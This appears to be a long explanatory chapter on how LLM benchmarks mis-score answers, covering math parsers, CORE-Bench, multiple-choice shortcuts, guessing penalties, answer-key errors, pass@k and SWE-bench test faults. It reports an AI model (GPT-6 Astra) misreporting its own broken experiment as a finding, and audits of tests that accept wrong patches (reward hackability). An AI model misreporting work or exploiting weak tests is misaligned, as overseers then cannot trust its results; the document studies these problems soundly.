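Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (February 2025) describes an unusually large example of false rejects that affected some models more than others. The company replaced the scorer for the part of its leaderboard made up of the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH, and re-scored all 3,751 submitted models.

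The old scorer expected each response to end with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It made errors in extracting, parsing and comparing answers. It extracted nothing from a response that ended with 5 in a LaTeX box. It parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0 and couldn't parse "100%" at all. When comparing answers, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

Switching to Math-Verify raised the number of problems marked correct by an average of 61 per model, or 4.66 points, but the gains varied widely. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old scorer couldn't read. On the algebra problems, where answers are often sets or matrices, a few models gained nearly 90 points. With the old scorer, the r in the formula for an observed score was close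 to 1 for some models and small for others.

The top 20 on the mathematics problems changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. On the full leaderboard, which included other tests, the top four stayed the same, but many models lower down rose by 200 places or more.

The old scores partly measured whether a model followed the required format, which every prompt demonstrated with five worked examples. But readers took the scores as a ranking of mathematical ability, and as Hugging Face points out, correct answers were marked wrong because of their format.

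Hugging Face said that the new parser had completely fixed the problems it listed. Results from Huang and colleagues that same year suggest that the new scorer still rejected about one in twenty correct answers on ordinary MATH problems. Hugging Face didn't compare the new verdicts with human labels, so some of the gains could come from wrong answers marked correct. Huang and colleagues measured high precision, though, so there were probably few of these.

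### CORE-Bench and the range of accepted answers

Some tasks have no single correct number because running the same code twice can give slightly different figures. *CORE-Bench* (2024) gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results, such as a model's test accuracy. To allow for variation, the benchmark's designers ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. An agent passes a task only if its answers to all of the task's questions are within their ranges.

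For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula gives a range of about m ± 5s. If the runs produce 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, then s is 0.01, and the scorer accepts anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. If all three runs produce the same number, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. This applied to most of the benchmark, because only 17 of its 181 questions had answers that varied between runs.

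An exact result can differ slightly on another machine because computers store most decimals approximately, and a different processor or software version may round them differently in the last few digits. The three manual runs didn't capture this variation. The method allowed the widest margin for noisy results and none for stable ones, so the scorer penalised an agent for a difference that had no scientific meaning.

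The fault became public in December 2025, when the benchmark's maintainers published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had found several grading errors while testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some came from the zero-width ranges, and others from vague questions where the scorer rejected a reasonable interpretation. The maintainers read the model's answers to eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. They also removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The model's score rose from 78% to 95%.

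The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the exact figures as 77.78% and 95.5%, which fit 35 of 45 tasks before the corrections and 42 of 44 afterwards. Seven more tasks passed after the corrections, so one of the eight had presumably passed already.

An earlier and larger rise, from 42% to 78%, came from replacing the benchmark's standard agent software, the program that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps, with Anthropic's Claude Code. The same model then completed more of the tasks, whereas the grading corrections changed only the verdicts on work it had already done.

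These errors had been in the benchmark since 2024, when the best agent solved 21% of the hardest level. They were hard to see then because nearly all failures were real. If a scorer never accepts a wrong answer, the share of apparent failures that are in fact correct is

ar / (1 − a + ar)

where a is the agent's true accuracy and r the false-reject rate. For Opus 4.5, the scorer rejected 7 of 42 correct results, so r was about 0.17, and 7 of its 9 apparent failures were mistakes by the scorer. An agent with a true accuracy of 20% and the same r would have about 35 real failures and only one or two false ones. Someone who read ten of its failures at random would probably find nothing wrong with the scoring.

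The false-reject rate can also rise as agents improve. The maintainers found that Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by correct methods they hadn't anticipated when writing the questions. Weaker agents rarely got far enough to reveal this problem. The maintainers conclude that automatic scoring was adequate for about the first 80% of the benchmark and that the last 20% needed manual checks.

Manually checking only one model's results can make a comparison unfair. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, only Opus 4.5 has a manually corrected score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running on the same software, has an automatic score of 62.22%, and some of its failures may also be grading errors. Unless someone regrades both models, the fair comparison is between their automatic scores, 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 78% for Opus 4.5. Regrading only the failures can only raise a score, so an evaluator who wants to find wrong answers that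 were marked correct has to read some of the passes too.

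## What a correct final answer does not show

Even if a scorer always found the final answer and correctly judged whether it meant the same as the key, its scores could still mislead. A model can reach a right answer without having the ability that readers take the score to measure, and the key itself may be wrong.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among several wrong ones. If a question asks for an integral and offers four formulas, a model that can't integrate can differentiate each formula, which is much easier, and pick the one that gives the original function. Sometimes a model doesn't need the question, because the options may reveal the answer, such as when three are variations on one idea and the fourth is unrelated.

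Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how much the options reveal about the correct answer. They trained a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used a benchmark's training questions or, if there were none, half of its test questions, then measured the model's accuracy on held-out questions.

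| Benchmark | Subject | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | Everyday scenes to complete | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level subjects | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

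TruthfulQA v2 and GoldenSwag were attempts to fix this problem. Critics had shown that a model could do well on the original TruthfulQA by picking the odd one out of four options, so the new version has only one wrong option. GoldenSwag is a selection of sounder questions from an older benchmark, HellaSwag, yet a model given only the options scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the new ones. The extra options made lucky guesses rarer, but they seem to have made the right option easier to spot. If the trained model recognises the right option on some share of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, that share would be about 19% for MMLU and 34% for MMLU-Pro.

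Chandak and colleagues trained their model to find such shortcuts, and without that training it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that is also given the question may not use them at all. These results therefore don't mean that a third of a model's MMLU-Pro score comes from shortcuts.

Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the hardest problems in MATH both with and without options, which gives a better idea of the effect on scores. The two sets of verdicts agreed poorly (0.26 on Scott's pi), and in 85% of the disagreements the model was marked correct only when it had options. Chandak and colleagues also showed it one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. Its accuracy was then about 50%, close to the roughly 52% it scored in free text, but agreement with the free-text verdicts was still only 0.43. At that level, the verdicts would differ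 on more than a quarter of the problems, so similar average scores are weak evidence that two formats measure the same thing.

Stronger models also lose points when the options are removed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested reached 60%. The ranking of the models also changed. A language model compared the free-text answers with the key, a method that a later section covers. Many multiple-choice questions can't be turned into free-text questions just by removing the options. Chandak and colleagues kept only those that people judged to have a single answer without the options, which excluded more than half of the original questions.

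### The trade-off in AusClinBench

Free-text questions remove the clues that multiple-choice options give, but they bring back the problem of matching answers to the reference. Epstein (2026) encountered both problems in *AusClinBench*, a benchmark of 142 questions on the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine. A program scores the answers by exact match. Each model answered every question once without help and once with the text of the governing rule.

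Some models seemed to fail even when they were given the rule. Epstein read many of the failed answers and found that they were often correct but worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". Epstein then gave eleven questions a fixed list of options and reran every model on them. The wrong options were answers that models had given earlier, or real alternatives from the same rule.

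On the nine questions converted to multiple choice in the main round, the number of cases in which a model failed both with and without the rule fell from 107 to 16. On one of these questions, no model had been right without the rule before the conversion, but 27 of 28 were right when given options. Random guessing can't explain that, since it would succeed at most a quarter of the time on any of these questions. Either the models had known the answer and worded it differently, or they could recognise it in a list but not produce it.

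Epstein's data fit both explanations. A program that ignored capital letters, dashes, underscores and leading articles would have changed only 25 of the 107 failures to passes, and a person would have to judge most of the others. Having someone read the old free-text answers before the switch would show how much of a gain comes from better scoring. Options don't always help. On another converted question, about a code for prescribing a subsidised medicine, all 28 models still failed without the rule.

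### Guessing and "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong scoring gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, which is more than it would get for saying "I don't know", however small p is.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses, gets ten of the 40 right and scores 70%, but also gives 30 false answers. A reader of the leaderboard would conclude that the second model can reliably answer more questions.

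Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps explain why models still make things up after training meant to stop it. They found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a model judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

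They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. That is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of three points and to 90% with a penalty of nine. To set the threshold at t, an evaluator deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) In the example above, a one-point penalty would lower the guesser's score to 40 and leave the other model's at 60.

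Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in each question. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one could each be right under a different penalty, and their ranking would depend on which penalty the evaluator had in mind. The choice of threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, because how much harm a mistake does depends on how the model is used.

False rejects also do more harm when wrong answers are penalized. With a false-reject rate of r and no false accepts, an answer is marked correct with probability p(1 − r), so answering raises the expected score only when p is above t/(1 − r). With a 90% threshold and r = 0.1, p would have to be above 1, which is impossible. A model that accounted for the scorer's errors would do best by never answering, so evaluators should fix the matching before they add a large penalty.

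AusClinBench explicitly let models decline to answer. In July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max answered 64.7% of the questions correctly without the rule, ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 61.8%. But Qwen got 32.4% wrong, while Kimi got 23.5% wrong and declined 14.7%. If each wrong answer lost a point, Kimi would lead by about 38 points to 32. Neither lead is large for a test of 136 questions, and nobody had told the models about a penalty. On five other questions, the correct response was that the guideline gives no directive, yet 82% of the answers stated one.

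Developers can change this behaviour by changing the reward in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-8B that was rewarded as highly for admitting uncertainty as for answering correctly. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual quiz, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that it got about 18% of all the questions right and 27% wrong. The original model rarely declined and gave wrong answers to around three quarters of the questions, but a benchmark that marks each response only as right or wrong would rank it higher because it got slightly more right.

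That reward has the opposite flaw, since a model could earn full marks by never answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for "I don't know" and found that moderate ones could cut wrong answers considerably with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

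| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 then raises the exact-match score by 49 points, from about 11% to 60%. At p = 0.5, the score is only about 0.1%. If p rises steadily as developers build larger models, the exact-match score will therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

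*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came mostly from the choice of metric. When they rescored the same outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3 models with a metric that gives partial credit, the sharp rises became gradual. Small test sets can also make improvement look more sudden than it is, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will probably get none of 200 questions right.

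Several researchers disagree. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already tried partial-credit metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, on three tasks with written answers, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smooth metrics, the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always gives the same option 100% would average 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% would score 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

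*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the same researchers' conclusion that abilities appear when a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain threshold, and that continuous metrics do not remove this threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, jumps whatever the metric. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

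The calculation shows that exact match can turn steady progress into a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump. Real errors are rarely independent, since one wrong digit often leads to others. A user may also care about the jump itself, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Exact match is better for deciding whether a model can do a task now, though a per-token score is more helpful for predicting when it will be able to do it.

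### Errors in the answer key

About 5% of the questions in GSM8K are faulty, as an earlier section reported, and harder benchmarks can be worse. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had people recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. They published the rechecked questions as MMLU-Redux. Some errors are unclear questions rather than wrong answer keys, so a model can still earn points on them. But once models score above 90%, a difference of two or three points may reflect which faulty keys they happen to match.

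Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers against published research and found that the research contradicted 29% of them. The exam's organisers later reviewed similar questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The gap between the two figures shows that even experts find the answers difficult to check. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

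The way the organisers chose questions probably contributed. They kept only those that leading models of the time had failed, and a model that knows the subject will always be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter leaves 97 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to 24%.

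An answer key can also go out of date. One AusClinBench question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after a case of acute rheumatic fever. The key, taken from a 2017 review, was ten years or until the age of 21, but the Australian guideline had changed the minimum to five years in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old rule and were marked correct.

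Epstein corrected the answer key and rescored the stored answers, which changed each model's score by only 0.7 points. But after the correction, it takes about 350 questions, rather than about 205, to show that the leading model falls short of a 95% standard. Small errors in a key matter more when an evaluator uses the score for a pass-or-fail decision.

Some outsiders now check benchmarks before relying on them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI had reviewed eight more benchmarks by October 2026. Epoch AI rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

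### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its interior into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points. A model that doubles the number for each added point will be right about five points but wrong about six, where the maximum is 31. If the test question uses five points, an exact-match scorer gives the model full credit for an answer reached with a wrong rule.

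Competition problems tend to have neat answers, and a model can often find one by working out a few small cases and extending the pattern, without showing that the pattern holds. A varied set of questions will expose a method that usually fails, but this one often succeeds. Graders of olympiad proofs read the whole argument and give few marks for a bare answer.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues applied that standard to models. Experts graded full solutions to the six problems of that year's US olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model in the study earned less than 5%, although several had done well in contests that score only the final answer. The olympiad problems are harder than the ones in those contests, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading the argument.

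*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), from an overlapping group, comes closer, because people graded the arguments behind the final answers. When an answer also needed a valid proof, accuracy fell slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro and much more for OpenAI's o3, so comparing the two on final answers alone would have been misleading. Models write far better proofs today, so the 2025 scores are out of date, but a correct final answer still doesn't show that the steps before it are reliable.

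### Word overlap in open text

A list of accepted answers can make exact match less rigid for short replies, but *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) says exact match is unlikely to be useful for summaries. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE give credit for shared words even when the meanings differ.

If the reference summary is "The council rejected the plan to close the library," the summary "The council approved the plan to close the library" shares eight of its nine words but means the opposite. "Councillors voted to keep the library open" is correct but shares only three. Adding more references would help the correct summary, but the false one would still score well. Chandak and colleagues note that word-overlap metrics correlate only weakly with human judgement.

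### Grading whole pieces of work by hand

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had one attempt per task and about as much context as a new employee would get. Its score was the share of Epoch AI's requirements for a human employee that its work met.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because they would have rejected or returned all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A check on whether the experiment ran and produced a report could easily have missed this error.

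The figures are much lower when only acceptable projects count. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compared agents' work on freelance projects with that of paid professionals. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the benchmark's launch did so on 2.5%.

In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, although their hand-graded scores were level. The hand grading covered 11 tasks with one attempt at each, so it could easily have missed a small difference. Epoch AI tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra,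 the top two on the index.

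## Scoring code by running tests

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Developers already use such tests to decide whether to accept one another's code, and Chen and colleagues gave this as perhaps the best reason to score models the same way. Because the evaluator has to run unknown code, they built a sandbox, an isolated environment, to stop generated programs from altering the computer or sending its data elsewhere.

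Tests can accept a wrong program, as the exercise on odd elements showed. They can also reject a correct one if they check a detail the task never specified.

### Scoring several attempts

Chen and colleagues scored their Codex models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, though, and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Drawing k attempts and noting whether any of them passes gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which varies a lot from run to run. Instead, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c attempts that pass, and calculate

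pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of groups without a pass. If fewer than k attempts failed, no such group exists and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's score is the average estimate over all problems.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass, and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts from ten, and 21 ways to pick five from the seven failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

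One shortcut is to use c/n as the value of p, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or 0.832. This is equivalent to drawing five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once, which lowers the chance of drawing at least one pass.

The 0.832 in this example would be correct if p were exactly 0.3, but the shortcut's estimates are too low on average. This is easiest to see in a smaller case, estimating pass@2 from two attempts by a model that passes half the time. The true value is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75.

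| Passes in two attempts | Probability | Shortcut | Formula of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The same thing happens with larger numbers because (1 − p)^k gets steeper as p falls. Underestimating p raises the apparent chance of failure more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. But it shrinks as n grows, so under the shortcut a model can seem to improve just because the evaluator drew more attempts.

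A model with a high pass@k can still give a user code that fails. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems in a single attempt and 77.5% in at least one of 100 attempts, but finding the attempt that worked required running the tests. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt that the model gave the highest average probability for each problem, 44.5% passed.

Repeated attempts also give a wrong program more chances to pass. If a model can't solve a problem but each attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing the tests anyway, at least one of 100 attempts will pass 87% of the time. Real errors are less random than that. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so the result depends on whether the model ever writes that program.

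### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each HumanEval problem requires a single short function. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real changes to 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report, that a developer has already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. It does not receive the tests or the developer's own fix, which the benchmark keeps as a reference patch.

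The scorer applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The model gets no credit for the task if any test in either group fails.

One task concerns sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` is meant to find every number whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division. According to the issue, the function leaves out 0 when asked which x makes x⁵ leave the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Zero is a correct answer because 289 is 17 × 17, so both remainders are 0. A fail-to-pass test can check that the function now returns 0, and pass-to-pass tests can check that it still solves other equations. A patch that returned 0 for everything would pass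 the first test but fail the others.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that the scorer runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix, so a patch can break something that another test file would have checked. The same paper shows a patch for a different sympy issue that passed even though it didn't raise the error that the reference patch correctly raises.

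Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people on each, and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests. But *RoboBugBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for repairs to robot software, notes that this screening measured whether tests reject valid patches, but not whether they accept wrong ones.

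### Wrong code that passes

Researchers had already found this weakness in HumanEval. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs, partly with a language model and partly by altering existing inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that pass@k fell by up to 28.9% with 80 times as many tests, and that about 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

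Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined how many SWE-bench Verified tasks would accept a wrong patch if someone searched for one. Of 49 tasks, 11 (22.4%) had at least one patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch when Rajan ran both on the same inputs. When a stronger model did the search, the share rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The tests were the same, so such a figure depends on the model searching as well as on the benchmark.

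An earlier version of the paper gave the lower figure as 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi repeat almost the same number. Rajan corrected it after finding that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the right fix. Even the corrected figures may be too high, because a patch that differs from the reference can still be a valid solution. The shares fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on an input that the issue describes. The sample covers only two of the 12 projects.

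These percentages give the share of tasks whose tests can pass a wrong patch. The false-accept rate f instead measures how often the tests pass a wrong patch that a model actually submits. A task might count toward the percentage only because its tests pass one strange patch that no ordinary agent would write.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and rescored real submissions from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it to fifth place, so the original tests' errors had favoured some agents over others.

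The change reduces that agent's passes from 394 to 311. If the new tests are right and the agent's original 106 failures were all real, it wrote 189 wrong patches and the old tests accepted 83 of them. That makes f about 0.44, although only about one in five of the agent's original passes was wrong.

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary widely for DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from leading models with the reference patches. In 542 cases (40%), the model's patch and the reference patch gave different results on a requirement stated in the instructions. After several rounds of review, Rajan counted only 12 of the 1,344 patches (0.9%) as wrong and called that a lower bound. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and runs, but much of the gap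 probably comes from how each decided that a patch was wrong. In Rajan's review, language models made that decision and no person checked the labels, so an audit of tests can itself rely on model judges.

Some patches pass their tests even though they are clearly wrong. Rajan found one among the patches that developers had used to train an open coding agent. It was for a web framework, and it set a cookie on every subdomain even when the user had chosen the option that is supposed to prevent this.

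Correct programs can fail newly added tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. When Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference patch. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed a longer set proved wrong on inspection.

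### Correct code that fails

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit to determine whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a separate team rechecked every fault they reported.

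The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests depend on an unnecessary detail. The issue is a request for class diagrams to show the type hints that programmers attach to their variables. The developer who fixed it wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails as soon as the test file loads.

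The sympy task about the missing zero has the other fault. The developer's change fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, and the tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks in the audit and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true share may be higher, since the engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those tasks reliably, so their tests can't have been rejecting most correct solutions.

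Eight months earlier, Epoch AI had made a lower estimate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) started with 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved. They inspected 40 and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%. They estimated a final range of 5% to 10%, or 25 to 50 tasks.

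Both audits looked for faults in tasks that were hard for models, but OpenAI later examined more tasks, put more people on each, and found faults in a larger share. Brand and Denain had judged tasks severely to get an upper bound, so OpenAI's higher figure suggests that a few people reading through tasks can miss many faults. For instance, the pylint issue looks fine until someone compares it with the first lines of the test file.

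If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, so the limit isn't exact, but the leading score of 80.9% was already close to it.

### Passing a faulty test from memory

A model can pass a test that checks for an unstated requirement if it has seen the original fix. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects that model developers also use as training data. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite a study that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model. OpenAI tested three newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

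OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the task description. While working on the task, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

A model can pass a sound task through skill or memory, and the score doesn't show which. A pass on a faulty task is stronger evidence of memory, unless the missing detail is easy to guess. On SWE-bench Verified, 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, so two equally skilled models could score that far apart if only one had the fixes in its training data.

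### SWE-Bench Pro

In its audit of 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. This second audit came out before the end of October, when a paper on repairing the benchmark cited it.

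OpenAI first ran an automated filter on the 731 public tasks, and it flagged 286. Two separate reviews then checked the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

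The audit found that some tests could reject valid solutions because they were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the instructions. Some instructions also pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

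Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then revised the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They consider a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Using that standard, they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

| Fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | Correct solutions fail |
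| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Grading program or environment is faulty | 247 | Correct solutions fail |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

Dan and colleagues counted a task as repaired if they changed any of its own files, so the total of 480 tasks, 66% of the benchmark, includes tasks that were not necessarily broken. For 223 tasks, they changed only grading files, for instance to run fewer unrelated tests. The first four rows of the table, which concern the instructions and the tests, add up to 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams sorted the faults differently.

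One discarded task asked for a new cache, a store of recent results. Its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. Another task had a test that rejected answers that followed the instructions. The instructions told the model to use a folder's name, and two agents reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removed the ending, which the instructions didn't mention.

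Dan and colleagues checked each repair to the instructions by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch write a solution from the new text. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to catch tests that reject correct patches, and it seems to have worked. Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the tests can be wrongly rejecting its patches on at most 0.6% of them.

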